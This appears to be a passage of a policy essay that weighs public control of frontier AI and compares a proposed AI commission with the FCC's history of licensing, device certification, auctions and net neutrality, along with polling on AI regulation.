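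Like Xiyue, many supporters of public control would divide the work between the public and experts, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) takes the same approach to AI in public spaces. The two roles are hard to separate completely, because how much risk is acceptable is a question of values, but to answer it sensibly people need some idea of how likely the harm is and what would be lost by a delay.

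The best-known philosophical attack on democratising AI is aimed at mass participation. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI:

1. It rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer to a demand for legitimacy.
2. It overlaps with institutions that already exist.
3. It uses up resources, which leads to injustices.
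4. It is morally short-sighted and creates moral problems of its own.
5. It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

The objection about legitimacy would weaken the case for public control the most, because if no one needs public authorisation to develop AI, the arguments from risk and power become much weaker. But Himmelreich ends by recommending that the administrative and executive parts of government become more democratic. A well-supervised agency fits that recommendation better than a citizens' assembly does, so his argument counts against assemblies at least as much as against a commission.

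Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, defend democratizing AI against eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken, while accepting that it may have drawbacks. Developers' own consultations cannot settle the matter. OpenAI funded experiments in public input in 2023, but One Project notes that the experiments never became binding. *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that participation exercises run by private companies "cannot stand in for democratic politics".

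Public control also means control by whichever officials hold power at the time, which worries people who distrust governments more than companies. A government could use power over AI to watch its citizens, reward friendly companies or influence what chatbots tell voters. Giving it that power might therefore leave the public with less control than before. The Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk makes this danger easier to imagine. Even One Project, which wants far more public control than most reformers do, calls the decision "arbitrary power".

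An honest majority can also abuse control. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley criticises a kind of democracy that looks for the majority's "true" values and pressures minorities to accept them. A commission would run that risk if it decided what a chatbot should say about religion, but mostly not if it tested whether models help people make biological weapons.

The government can intervene even if AI stays in private hands. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department both acted against Anthropic in 2026, when there was no AI commission. A new statute could narrow such powers, require officials to publish their reasons and let courts review them. Anyone who doubts that Congress would write such a careful law, or that presidents would respect it, still has a reason to prefer weaker public powers.

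Finally, opponents can argue that a new authority is unnecessary because the public already decides through ordinary law. On this view, Congress should create a special authority only where general law fails, and courts can already make companies pay for fraud, negligence and defective products, whatever technology they use. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that restraints on AI might rely more on existing laws such as product liability and on stronger export controls. Relying on ordinary law has democratic merits, since elected legislatures and public courts make the rules and juries of ordinary citizens often apply them. Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose information. MacCleery cites a trial that revealed an admission in an internal Meta memo that the company's product "exploits weaknesses in the human psychology".

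However, a court usually acts after the damage, and money cannot compensate the dead. Victims of a large attack might be unable to prove which model helped the attacker, and their losses could exceed the developer's assets. General law is much better suited to a chatbot's bad financial advice than to an engineered pandemic. How much a special regulator would need to do depends largely on how seriously one takes catastrophic risk.

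### What the polls show

The Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,202 US adults between 24 and 27 September 2026 for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. It found that 91 per cent considered it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

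"Guardrails" could mean almost anything that makes AI safer, including a company's filter, a state law, an industry standard or a federal commission. Even the voluntary White House accord, which the president announced two days after the survey ended, might satisfy someone who had answered "very important". Support is lower when the wording is less comforting. *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (Axios, 2026) reports that 61 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats in a Vanderbilt University poll favoured "regulating" AI. The results came out in March, so some of the difference may reflect the events of the following six months.

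People who distrust AI companies do not necessarily trust the government. The polling centre AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 31 per cent approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI and 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job. An independent commission might appeal to people who dislike both parties, or they might see it as one more part of a government they distrust.

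Some pollsters have asked about more specific proposals. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, while Anthropic's newest models were offline on government orders. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey of voters. The progressive group Navigator Research asked whether people wanted more or less regulation in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A memo by the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) cites an older YouGov poll.

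| Proposal | Support | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI systems | 91% of adults call them very or somewhat important | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Independent safety standards for developers, even if they slow development | 86% of adults | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Federal authority to block a risky AI system | 80% of adults | Verasight, June 2026 |
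| Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% of voters | Harvard CAPS/Harris, in MediaPost, October 2026 |
| More regulation of AI | 66% of Americans | Navigator Research, October 2026 |
| A federal agency to regulate AI | 56% of voters | YouGov, in Public Citizen, August 2023 |

The Harvard CAPS/Harris result is the closest to evidence of public support for a commission. An earlier survey reported by The Fulcrum also found 74 per cent in favour of a new federal AI agency, including 68 per cent of Republicans. These results are direct evidence that most Americans like the idea of an agency, but a "bipartisan government agency" could have one head or five, and it could license models or only inspect them. In the YouGov poll, 82 per cent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, but only 56 per cent backed a federal agency.

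Majorities also favour arrangements that would compete with a federal commission. One Project cites a poll in which 66 per cent supported citizen panels to help set AI rules. In a May 2025 survey quoted by Public Citizen, voters trusted the states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts outside both government and the industry. That finding supports a private body of auditors at least as well as it supports a commission of independent specialists, because commissioners would be government officials.

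## How does the FCC work, and what would an AI commission copy from it?

Many of the more detailed plans for a federal AI agency borrow from the FCC, which regulates communication by radio, television, wire, satellite and cable. Congress created the FCC in 1934 to replace the Federal Radio Commission, which Congress had set up in 1927 because American radio stations were interfering with one another's broadcasts.

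### Interference and the airwaves

When two nearby stations transmit on the same frequency, their signals interfere with each other. The Radio Act of 1912 required every station to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor, but gave him almost no power to refuse one. This hardly mattered while there were more frequencies than stations. *Nat. Broadcasting Co. v. U. S.*, a 1943 U.S. Supreme Court decision usually called the NBC case, recounts how the system broke down. The first standard broadcast stations opened in 1921, and by 1923 several hundred were sharing two frequencies. The government then opened 96 channels, but by November 1925 almost 600 stations had filled them all and another 175 applicants were waiting.

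Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, tried to make room for all the stations by limiting their power and hours. A court had already held that he could not refuse a qualified applicant because of interference, and in April 1926 another held that he could not control frequencies, power or hours either. In July the acting attorney general agreed, and the next day Hoover gave up regulating and asked the stations to regulate themselves. Almost 200 new stations went on the air in the following seven months, and existing ones changed frequency and raised their power as they liked, until, in the Court's words, "nobody could be heard."

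Hoover's appeal failed partly because a station that turned its power down gained nothing if its neighbour did not. AI developers give a similar reason for not slowing down alone. But interference ruined the stations' own broadcasts, so they had a strong interest in having a regulator. An industry conference had asked Congress for legislation in 1925. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the industry, so developers have less reason to want strict rules.

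Congress ruled out private ownership of radio channels when it passed the Radio Act in February 1927. The U.S. Congress' *United States Radio Act of 1927* (1927) asserts federal "control" over the channels and lets private parties have "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof". It also requires applicants to give up any claim to a frequency based on having used it before. The law doesn't declare that the public owns the spectrum, although people often trace public ownership of the airwaves to it, as Topper does.

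Congress expected the new commission to handle licensing for only a year. The Secretary of Commerce would then take over most of its powers, leaving the commission to settle disputes and revoke licences. Instead, Congress kept extending the arrangement, and in 1934 it put radio and interstate telephones and telegraphs under a single regulator, the FCC.

### Commissioners, staff and money

The FCC has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *The Commission*, one term normally expires each year. The governing statute, the U.S. Code's *Federal Communications Commission*, bars commissioners from holding other jobs or owning shares in companies the FCC significantly regulates. Someone who replaces a commissioner mid-term serves only the rest of that term.

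The president also chooses the chair, who acts as chief executive and delegates daily management to a managing director, according to NTIA's *Federal Communications Commission (FCC)*. Each commissioner has one vote, but the chair directs the staff and decides what comes up for a vote. A president with one friendly member on the commission can therefore change its agenda on the first day, before appointing a majority.

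No more than three commissioners may belong to one party, but this rule does not guarantee the minority party any seats. Presidents and senators have usually given it seats by pairing nominees from the two parties, which Senator Maria Cantwell called "longstanding practice" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Will Oppose Olivia Trusty for FCC Commissioner*. The custom has weakened. Since June 2025 the FCC has had only three members, the Republicans Brendan Carr and Olivia Trusty and the Democrat Anna Gomez. When President Trump nominated another Republican, Danielle Thumann, without a Democrat, the Republican senator Thom Tillis put a hold on her nomination. Neenan (2026), in *Thuman Excluded from Senate Republicans’ Package of Trump Nominees*, reported on 2 December that Republican leaders had left her out of a group of 103 nominees they hoped to confirm before the new Congress.

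Gomez's term ended on 30 June 2026. Fierce Network's *Trump FCC pick Danielle Thumann puts FCC partisan balance in spotlight* reports that she can stay only until January 2027. The statute seems to give her another year, because it lets commissioners serve until the end of the session of Congress that begins after their term expires. When she leaves, the FCC will have two members, one short of the three it needs for a quorum, unless the Senate has confirmed someone else.

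The FCC briefly lost its quorum in June 2025. Cooley's *FCC About to Have Only Two Commissioners (Less Than a Quorum)* (2025) explained that the staff could still handle routine business, but that questions the FCC had never faced would have to wait for a quorum. An AI commission without a quorum would probably stall sooner, since so many questions about frontier models are new.

The FCC's staff work in bureaus that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission* (2025), largely follow the divisions of the 1934 Act. There are bureaus for media, wireless services, wired networks and satellites. The Enforcement Bureau investigates violations, and the Office of Engineering and Technology supplies much of the technical knowledge.

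The industry pays for nearly all of this. In its budget request for 2027, the FCC reports $416.1 million in regulatory fees for the 2026 financial year, enough to cover its ordinary running costs without taxpayers' money. Congress still decides each year how much the agency may collect and spend, so the fees do not free it from political control. The FCC has shrunk from the equivalent of 1,933 full-time staff in 2000 to 1,404 in 2026, and it has asked for 1,294 in 2027.

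### A rule on its way to the Supreme Court

The dispute behind the NBC case shows how far an agency can stretch its powers. In the 1930s most large radio stations had contracts with national networks such as NBC, and the FCC began investigating those contracts in 1938. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* explains that the FCC could not regulate the networks directly, so it wrote rules about which stations could have a licence.

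One rule concerned advertising rates. NBC thought national advertisers should pay the same price for a station's time whether they bought it from the network or from the station. The FCC saw this as a way to stop stations competing with the network, so it proposed to refuse a licence to any station whose network contract prevented it from setting its own rates for time outside network programmes, or penalised it for doing so.

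According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the FCC issued its network rules on 2 May 1941 and amended them on 11 October, and the broadcasters sued on 30 October. The Court first ruled, in 1942, that the lawsuits could go ahead. A lower court then dismissed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1943, five years after the FCC's investigation began.

NBC argued that the FCC was only a kind of traffic officer, there to keep signals from interfering with each other. The Court replied that Congress had also given the FCC "the burden of determining the composition of that traffic". The FCC's authority came from the public-interest standard, which lets it grant, refuse or condition a licence according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The justices thought a purely technical test could not work, because if two qualified applicants wanted the same frequency, the FCC would need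 some other reason to prefer one of them. The Court said the FCC should compare the service each would give to listeners.

To make a rule today, the FCC must publish a proposal and take public comments, as the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires. It replies to the comments before the commissioners vote on a final text. A company that objects can ask the FCC to reconsider, or go to a federal appeals court, usually within 60 days of the final order. The court checks whether Congress gave the FCC the power it used and whether the FCC adequately explained its decision.

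### A licence from application to renewal

Under the 1927 Act, someone who wanted to open a station applied in writing and under oath. The application covered the applicant's citizenship, character, finances and technical qualifications, as well as the station's owners, location, frequency, power, hours and purpose. If the commission found that the station would serve the public interest, it granted the licence. Otherwise it had to offer the applicant a hearing before refusing.

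A broadcasting licence lasted at most three years and gave its holder no right to the frequency afterwards. The holder could not sell the licence without the commission's written consent. The commission could revoke the licence for false statements, for breaking the rules, or for failing to operate the station as promised. In wartime or another national emergency, the president could close any station or take it over, with compensation. An AI law that copied this clause would let the president bypass the independent commission.

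The modern process follows the same outline. A successful applicant gets a construction permit, builds the station, and then receives a licence for up to eight years. Before the licence expires, the station applies for renewal and the public can object. The FCC must renew the licence if the station has served the public interest and has no serious violations or pattern of abuse. It may not compare the station with a rival that wants the same frequency, so an established broadcaster is fairly secure.

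The way the FCC chooses between new applicants has changed much more. For decades it set aside bands for particular uses, divided them into licences, and held hearings to decide who should get each one, as *Beyond Coase* describes. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued that this system was not needed to prevent interference. If people could buy and sell clear rights to frequencies, prices would direct the frequencies to whoever valued them most, as they do with land. According to *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity OF Ronald Coase*, communications policy experts mocked his proposal for auctions.

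According to Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, lotteries began to replace hearings in 1981, but Congress did not allow auctions until 1993, and at first it excluded radio and television. Hazlett attributes the delay partly to regulators' interest in influencing broadcasters. The FCC says auctions have since raised more than $233.5 billion. Somebody had to allocate frequencies because they were scarce, but lotteries and auctions show that officials did not have to judge which applicants deserved them.

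### Equipment certification

Nobody needs a licence to use a Wi-Fi router, because the FCC leaves some frequencies open to everyone. ITIF's *Coase and WiFi* (2015) defends this approach as consistent with Coase's economics. The FCC prevents interference on these frequencies by regulating the devices instead of their users. The 1927 Act already let the commission regulate radio apparatus "with respect to its external effects".

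A company that wants to sell a new phone or router in the United States must normally go through the following steps.

1. It sends a sample to a private laboratory that an accreditation body has assessed and the FCC recognises.
2. The laboratory measures the device's emissions by published methods and compares them with the FCC's limits.
3. A separate private organisation, called a telecommunication certification body, reviews the results. If the device passes, it issues the certification and enters it in a public FCC database.
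4. Certification bodies later retest some of the products they have approved. The FCC can demand samples itself, withdraw a certification, or stop recognising a laboratory.

Many devices that are not meant to transmit, such as ordinary computer equipment, need only the supplier's declaration that they meet the numerical limits. Between 30 and 88 megahertz, for example, the limit for a home computer is a field of 100 microvolts per metre at a distance of three metres. Two competent laboratories testing the same machine should get nearly the same result.

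An independent verification organisation would do a similar job for AI. It is a private body, approved by government, that checks whether a developer's safety measures are adequate and followed. As in the FCC's system, the government would not have to employ every tester and could withdraw approval from careless ones. Both systems have a weakness, because the company being tested usually chooses and pays the tester. The FCC reduces this problem with accreditation and retesting. In 2025 it also voted to bar laboratories that foreign adversaries own or control.

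The harder problem is deciding what counts as a pass. People haven't agreed on a unit for how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, or on how much help is too much. Test results also depend on who is asking, which tools the model can use, and how long the testers keep trying. If testers find no dangerous ability, they may have asked the wrong questions. More precise measurement would not have settled the Fable 5 dispute, because officials and Anthropic disagreed about which measurement mattered.

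Models also change after testing. A manufacturer may need new approval if it alters a certified device in a way that affects its emissions, but hardware changes slowly. A developer can adjust a model's safeguards overnight, and if it publishes the model's weights, anyone with enough skill can remove those safeguards.

At first, certification would work best for requirements that a laboratory could check more clearly, such as whether a developer had run the required tests, protected its weights against theft to a stated standard, and kept the promised records. This would be useful, but a certificate would not show that a model was safe in the way that an FCC certificate shows that a router stays within its emission limits.

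### From digital platforms to frontier AI

The recent proposals for an FCC-style agency began with social media and search engines. Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge made an early case for one in an e-book on a proposed Digital Platform Act, with a foreword by former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler. Wheeler then developed his own plan with former FCC counsel Phil Verveer and former Justice Department antitrust counsel Gene Kimmelman, as Axios' *Former government officials argue for a new tech agency* (2020) reported.

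In *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* (2020), Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman call for a Digital Platform Agency to supervise dominant technology companies. They think competition lawsuits are too slow to be enough on their own. They point out that the government sued American Express in October 2010 and the Supreme Court did not decide the case until June 2018.

The agency would apply two principles of common law, the law that judges have built up through their decisions. A duty of care requires companies to look for the harm their products might cause and reduce it. In 1916 a New York court held the carmaker Buick responsible for a defective wooden wheel, even though another company had made it. A duty to deal requires a company that controls an essential service to offer it to everyone on fair terms, as ferry operators once had to carry any traveller.

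Companies and other interested groups would help write detailed codes of conduct, which the agency would approve and enforce. According to the appendix *A New Approach to Regulation* (2020), the agency would act on its own if the result was not good enough. Wheeler and his co-authors reject any system in which companies must ask permission first, because they think such systems are too rigid for fast-moving technology. The plan therefore copies the FCC's form as an expert agency but leaves out licences, the feature many people most associate with the FCC.

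The duty of care fits frontier AI well, but the duty to deal fits less well because wide access to a model can be dangerous. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners for this reason. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) nevertheless proposes that an independent agency first make developers offer computing power and models on fair terms. It argues that safety audits can follow only once outsiders can see and test the systems. It makes an exception for national security and safety, but that exception could cover most of the important cases involving the most capable models. An agency could also inspect a model without forcing its developer to sell access to rivals.

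Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, turned much of the 2020 plan into a bill. His Digital Platform Commission Act, introduced in 2022, would have created a five-member commission with a council of experts and industry representatives to draft codes. He reintroduced it in 2023 with wording that explicitly covered AI. That year the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Lindsey Graham introduced a bill for a Digital Consumer Protection Commission, also with five members. Their bill brought back the licence, which the largest platforms would have needed to operate and which the commission could have revoked for repeated and serious lawbreaking. Congress passed neither bill.

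In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman recommended to senators that a new agency license the most advanced AI systems, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Would Establish Commission To Explore AI Regulation*. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Representative Ted Lieu also called for an agency in 2023, arguing that it would be nimbler than Congress and could reverse its own mistakes. The bill he then introduced with two colleagues proposed only a 20-member panel to study AI regulation and recommend rules.

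Two proposals from 2026 are broader. The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa has drafted sample legislation for an AI commission that would work with existing agencies but have "final authority over all A.I. related concerns", according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). The commission would cover bank loan software and hospital diagnostic tools as well as frontier models, and it could overrule agencies that know those fields better.

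Topper's proposed Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission, which would act as trustee of public-domain knowledge, comes closest to copying the original FCC. CounterPunch published the plan on 2 April 2026. In a later essay, Topper (2026) says the commission would write the rules for how AI uses public information, so that models follow society's existing laws rather than principles written by company executives. He also praises the Sanders stock plan, partly because it would compensate the public for the use of its asset.

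### Where the comparison holds

| FCC feature | Does it suit frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Several members, staggered terms and a party limit | Yes, though the limit does not guarantee the minority a seat |
| Published proposals, public comment and court review | Yes |
| Funding from industry fees | Yes, but a few large companies would pay most of the bill |
| Private laboratories that test to public standards | In part, where there is an agreed test |
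| Licences | Only if the danger justifies them, since there are no frequencies to share |
| A broad public-interest standard | Poorly; a list of specific risks would give clearer guidance |
| Special powers over content | No, if they depend on scarcity |
| Power to shut down a licence holder | For models on a company's own servers, but not for copies of published weights |

Topper's comparison between knowledge and spectrum is the weakest part of the FCC analogy. A station that uses a frequency prevents its neighbours from using it, but Shakespeare's plays remain available to everybody after a developer trains a model on them. Wheeler and his co-authors call data in general "non-rivalrous", meaning that several people can use it at once. Putting a trustee in charge would reverse the ordinary meaning of the public domain, which is that anyone may use the work without asking. Developers also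 train on a great deal of copyrighted writing, which Topper's trusteeship would not cover.

Computing power is a better candidate for a scarce resource. Advanced chips and electricity are limited, and few companies can afford enough of both to train a frontier model. But this is ordinary commercial scarcity. One developer's training run may raise the price of another's, but it doesn't disrupt it the way radio stations on the same frequency disrupt each other. If a few companies control the supply, that is a reason for competition rules like those Wheeler favours, but a poor reason for officials to choose who may build a model.

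An AI commission would not need to justify its powers by scarcity or public ownership, because the FCC often doesn't. The FCC regulates telephone companies that own their wires, and it limits radio emissions from privately owned computers. Congress based those powers on its authority over interstate commerce. The FCC also regulates cable television under separate powers, since, as Topper notes, broadcasting rules could not apply to a service that travels over private networks. AI models also run on privately owned machines. The danger a model poses to other people is a better basis for regulating it than a claim of public ownership over its training data.

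*The Logic of Scarcity* (Benjamin, 2002) explains that the Supreme Court lets the government regulate broadcasters more freely than printing presses because it considers spectrum unusually scarce. A chatbot does not take up a channel that another speaker needs, so a commission that ordered AI systems to be truthful, as Topper wants, could not count on the same leniency. Someone in the government would also have to decide what was true. Topper calls this kind of First Amendment objection foolish but does not explain how his rule would survive it. A rule against helping people build biological weapons would raise far fewer difficulties, though a court might still examine it.

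The public-interest standard also loses much of its purpose for AI. The Supreme Court defended it as a way to choose between two applicants for one frequency, but an AI commission could approve every model that met the requirements. Congress would still need to leave the commission some room for judgement, because it cannot list every danger in advance. The justices in the NBC case accepted broad powers partly because radio was changing so fast, and that argument applies at least as well to AI. But Congress could let the commission decide only how to test for harms that Congress has named.

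In one respect, AI calls for a stronger regulator than the FCC. The FCC can correct most mistakes after they happen, because a station's interference ends when someone turns off the transmitter. Anthropic could likewise withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on its own servers. If it had published the weights, people around the world could have copied them, and no agency could have recalled them. The case for checking a model before release is therefore strongest when the developer plans to publish the weights, and weaker when it can still switch the model off.

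## What does the FCC's record show?

The FCC has done best at keeping radio signals from interfering with each other, the job that led Congress to create it. It has done worse at keeping communications markets competitive, and its policies on the most disputed questions change when the presidency changes hands.

### Interference, devices and auctions

The airwaves are far more crowded but much more orderly than in 1926, though the FCC still has to police them. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Tom Wheeler describes how the agency traces unlicensed "pirate" stations using vehicles with direction-finding equipment. One station it closed while he was chairman consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. New pirates keep appearing because the equipment is cheap, but most of them reach only a small area.

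The device rules have worked too. Phones, routers and televisions run side by side in most homes without trouble, though nobody can say exactly how much interference the rules have prevented. The toy Tickle Me Elmo had to meet FCC limits because it emitted a weak radio signal when it giggled, but the agency did not tell the manufacturer how to design it.

Auctions moved frequencies to new uses much faster than hearings had. According to Diya TV, the 2020 auction of the C-band, a range well suited to 5G phone networks, raised a record $80 billion for 280 megahertz. That is about a third of everything FCC auctions have raised. Verizon and AT&T made most of the winning bids by value, so the auction did little to help smaller rivals.

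The C-band also caused a dispute with the Federal Aviation Administration, which warned that the new signals might interfere with the altimeters pilots rely on to land in poor visibility. The FCC had decided in 2020 that a gap of 220 megahertz between the two uses would be enough. Verizon and AT&T nevertheless delayed their launch twice, and in January 2022 they agreed to keep some transmitters near airports switched off. The FCC had not settled even this familiar kind of technical question with the FAA, and an AI commission's work would overlap with that of many more agencies.

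### Competition after the 1996 Act

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let telephone and cable companies enter each other's markets and told the FCC to stop established companies from blocking newcomers. Wheeler recalls in a February 2026 essay for Brookings that the agency carried out more than 100 rulemakings and other actions to implement the law. Some competition followed. Rivals such as MCI and Sprint helped make long-distance calls a cheap commodity, and cable companies began to sell telephone service.

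Local telephone competition went less well. Congress required the established companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals, but left the FCC to decide which parts. Courts rejected the FCC's decisions in 1999, 2002 and 2004. By then many of the new companies that relied on leased lines had gone bankrupt, partly because investors stopped lending to them after the technology bubble burst.

Wheeler writes that "scale won" in the end. Ownership of broadcasting became more concentrated, a few national companies bought up local cable operators, and AT&T reassembled much of the monopoly that an antitrust case had split up in the 1980s. He blames the market's tendency towards size and concludes that competition policy needs constant vigilance. But the FCC approved many of the mergers. Revolving Door Project's *Unmasking FCC's Revolving Door with Telecom Giants* (2024) points out that Wheeler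 himself approved AT&T's purchase of DirecTV and Charter's purchase of Time Warner Cable. He was less accommodating to Comcast, which dropped its own bid for Time Warner Cable in 2015 after FCC and Justice Department staff opposed it.

### Wheeler's case against licences

Wheeler ran perhaps the largest licensing programme in the federal government, and the experience left him opposed to licensing AI. He argues that the first effect of a licence is to stop everyone else from doing the same thing. Spectrum licences were originally meant to promote diverse voices, competition and fairness as well as prevent interference. Over the years the industry got the government to weaken or drop the duties that served those goals, while the protection from competitors remained. Licence holders became near-monopolies with little need to innovate, and they used their wealth to gain political power. He calls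 the licence a "blunt instrument" for overseeing how companies behaved.

Wheeler was replying to Sam Altman's 2023 call for a licensing agency. He thinks that licensing only the most powerful systems would give the largest developers a "golden ticket" and miss the many smaller models that anyone can download and alter. He compares those models to pirate radio. If anything, the comparison understates the difficulty, because the FCC can seize a transmitter, but a regulator could not easily seize every copy of a downloaded model.

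Part of his argument depends on the scarcity of spectrum, so it would not apply to an AI commission that licensed every developer who passed its tests. Expensive tests might still keep small companies out, which would give established developers a reason to lobby for such tests. His point about the erosion of duties is harder to answer because it does not depend on scarcity. An agency enforces a licence's conditions by threatening to revoke it, and that threat is hard to believe when millions of people depend on the licence holder.

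Wheeler nevertheless calls Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea". He would keep the standards and the new agency but drop the licence. The standards would apply to every AI provider, large or small, and would cover AI's effects on people, as the Elmo rule covered the toy's signal rather than its design. Industry groups already write technical standards quickly, but they tend to leave out the consequences for everyone else. So the agency would approve and enforce standards of behaviour that companies and civil society had helped to write, as in his 2020 plan. He wants a new body because his experience at the FCC convinced him that statutes written for industrial-age problems work badly for digital ones.

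His 2026 writing concentrates on market power. The February essay predicts that developers will move into applications as competition reduces their profits on models, and that they could use their control of computing power and models to shut out rivals. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) say in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that whoever controls this infrastructure will determine whether entrepreneurs or oligopolists build the applications. Wheeler turned to decisions inside the frontier developers in September, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Brookings' *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* followed in October, soon after the White House accord.

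His plan opens up the market before it introduces safety audits. This makes it less useful to someone who mainly fears mass-casualty attacks, because a regulator cannot undo a pandemic the way it can repair a market over several years. In March he and Bill Baer wrote for Brookings that the concentration of decisions in a few hands was a more immediate risk than machines escaping human control.

### Ten years of net neutrality

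Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block or slow down lawful websites and apps, or favour some over others. The FCC's power to require it depends on which of two categories in the 1996 Act broadband belongs to. A "telecommunications service" carries the user's data unchanged, and its provider is a common carrier, with a duty to serve customers on fair terms. An "information service" lets people acquire, store or process information, and the FCC has much less power over it. The Act does not name broadband in either definition.

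| FCC decision | Majority | Vote | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015: broadband is a telecommunications service; net neutrality rules adopted | Democratic | 3–2 | Upheld in 2016 |
| 2017: broadband is an information service; rules repealed | Republican | 3–2 | Mostly upheld in 2019 |
| 2024: broadband is a telecommunications service again; rules restored | Democratic | 3–2 | Struck down in January 2025 |

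Congress did not change the relevant wording of the law between these decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington could uphold the first two because judges then had to accept any reasonable agency interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Two months earlier, the commission had voted along party lines to restore the rules (Hamilton 2024).

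A different appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, first blocked the new rules ten days before most of them would have taken effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025). On 2 January 2025, three judges unanimously held that broadband is an information service. In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the court linked each reversal to a change of administration and wrote that judges can now "end the FCC's vacillations". Four public-interest groups decided in August 2025 not to appeal because they considered the political climate too hostile, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025). Over a decade of argument, the FCC's strongest rules had been in force for about three years, and net neutrality was left to states such as California.

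Republicans repealed the rules within eleven months of President Trump's first inauguration, while Democrats took more than three years under President Biden to restore them. Biden was slow to nominate a fifth commissioner, and his first choice could not win confirmation, so the commission had two members from each party until September 2023.

In *Partisans & Partisan Commissions*, Brown and Candeub (2010) examined more than 8,000 final orders that FCC commissioners voted on between 1977 and 2003, and found that the overwhelming majority were unanimous. They estimated that when the chair supported an order, a commissioner from the same party also supported it 95.8 per cent of the time, and one from the other party 92.1 per cent. The differences between individual commissioners were far larger than this gap between parties. Under a chair from the opposing party, Ervin Duggan had a 97 per cent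 chance of agreeing and Benjamin Hooks a 73 per cent chance.

The chair's control of the agenda accounts for much of this agreement. An average over thousands of orders also gives a minor licensing matter the same weight as net neutrality. Dissents became more common after 1997. Brown and Candeub suggest this was partly because each party's leaders had begun to choose their own side's commissioners, instead of looking for people acceptable to both parties.

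Reed Hundt, who was chairman until that year, tried to make almost every decision unanimous. He recalls in his 2026 essay that a divided vote would have made it easier for courts to overturn the FCC and harder for him to win over the industry. An AI commission could probably agree unanimously on most testing procedures, but an order to withdraw a popular model would be much more likely to divide it along party lines.

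### Commissioners and the industry

In January 2011 Meredith Attwell Baker, a Republican commissioner, voted to let Comcast take over NBCUniversal. The commission approved the deal by four votes to one, so it would have passed without her, although the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, calls hers the deciding vote. Four months later she announced that she was leaving to work for NBCUniversal. She denied having contact with Comcast about a job while she was considering the merger. An opinion article published by KUNC (2011) complained that the rules barred her from lobbying the FCC for two years but let her lobby Congress immediately.

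Baker became head of CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, in 2014. When she retired in 2025, the former FCC chairman Ajit Pai took over, TV Technology reported. Pai had been a Verizon lawyer before he joined the FCC, and in 2017 he led the repeal of net neutrality, a change Verizon and other providers wanted. Another former chairman, Michael Powell, became head of NCTA, the cable industry's association, in 2011. Brookings' *Tom Wheeler* records that Wheeler had run both associations before he became FCC chairman.

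Wheeler's career also shows that a regulator's past jobs are a poor guide to how he will regulate. He had once represented the cable and wireless industries, but as chairman he pushed through the 2015 net neutrality rules, which those industries fought in court. Kenneth Cox, a former commissioner, went to work for MCI in 1971, when it was a small challenger to AT&T. According to the KUNC article, his knowledge of the federal bureaucracy helped MCI supply evidence in the case that broke up AT&T's monopoly.

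In the subtitle of *Captured Agency*, Alster calls the FCC "dominated by the industries it presumably regulates", but studies of how commissioners vote have had mixed results. The political scientist William Gormley found in 1979 that commissioners who came from broadcasting were more likely to favour broadcasters. In 1986 Jeffrey Cohen, who examined the jobs commissioners held before and after their terms, found that an industry background did little to explain their votes.

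Voting records may miss companies' influence on the FCC because they don't include proposals that the chair never puts forward. In a 2020 study, Pawel Popiel instead sorted the contents of 7,530 speeches and statements by commissioners from 1994 to 2017 into 24 topics. According to NewsLab's summary, he found that both party and industry ties affected which topics commissioners discussed. That is consistent with companies influencing the agenda, but commissioners who talk about an industry's concerns may simply be the kind of people who want to work in it.

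### The 22 million comments

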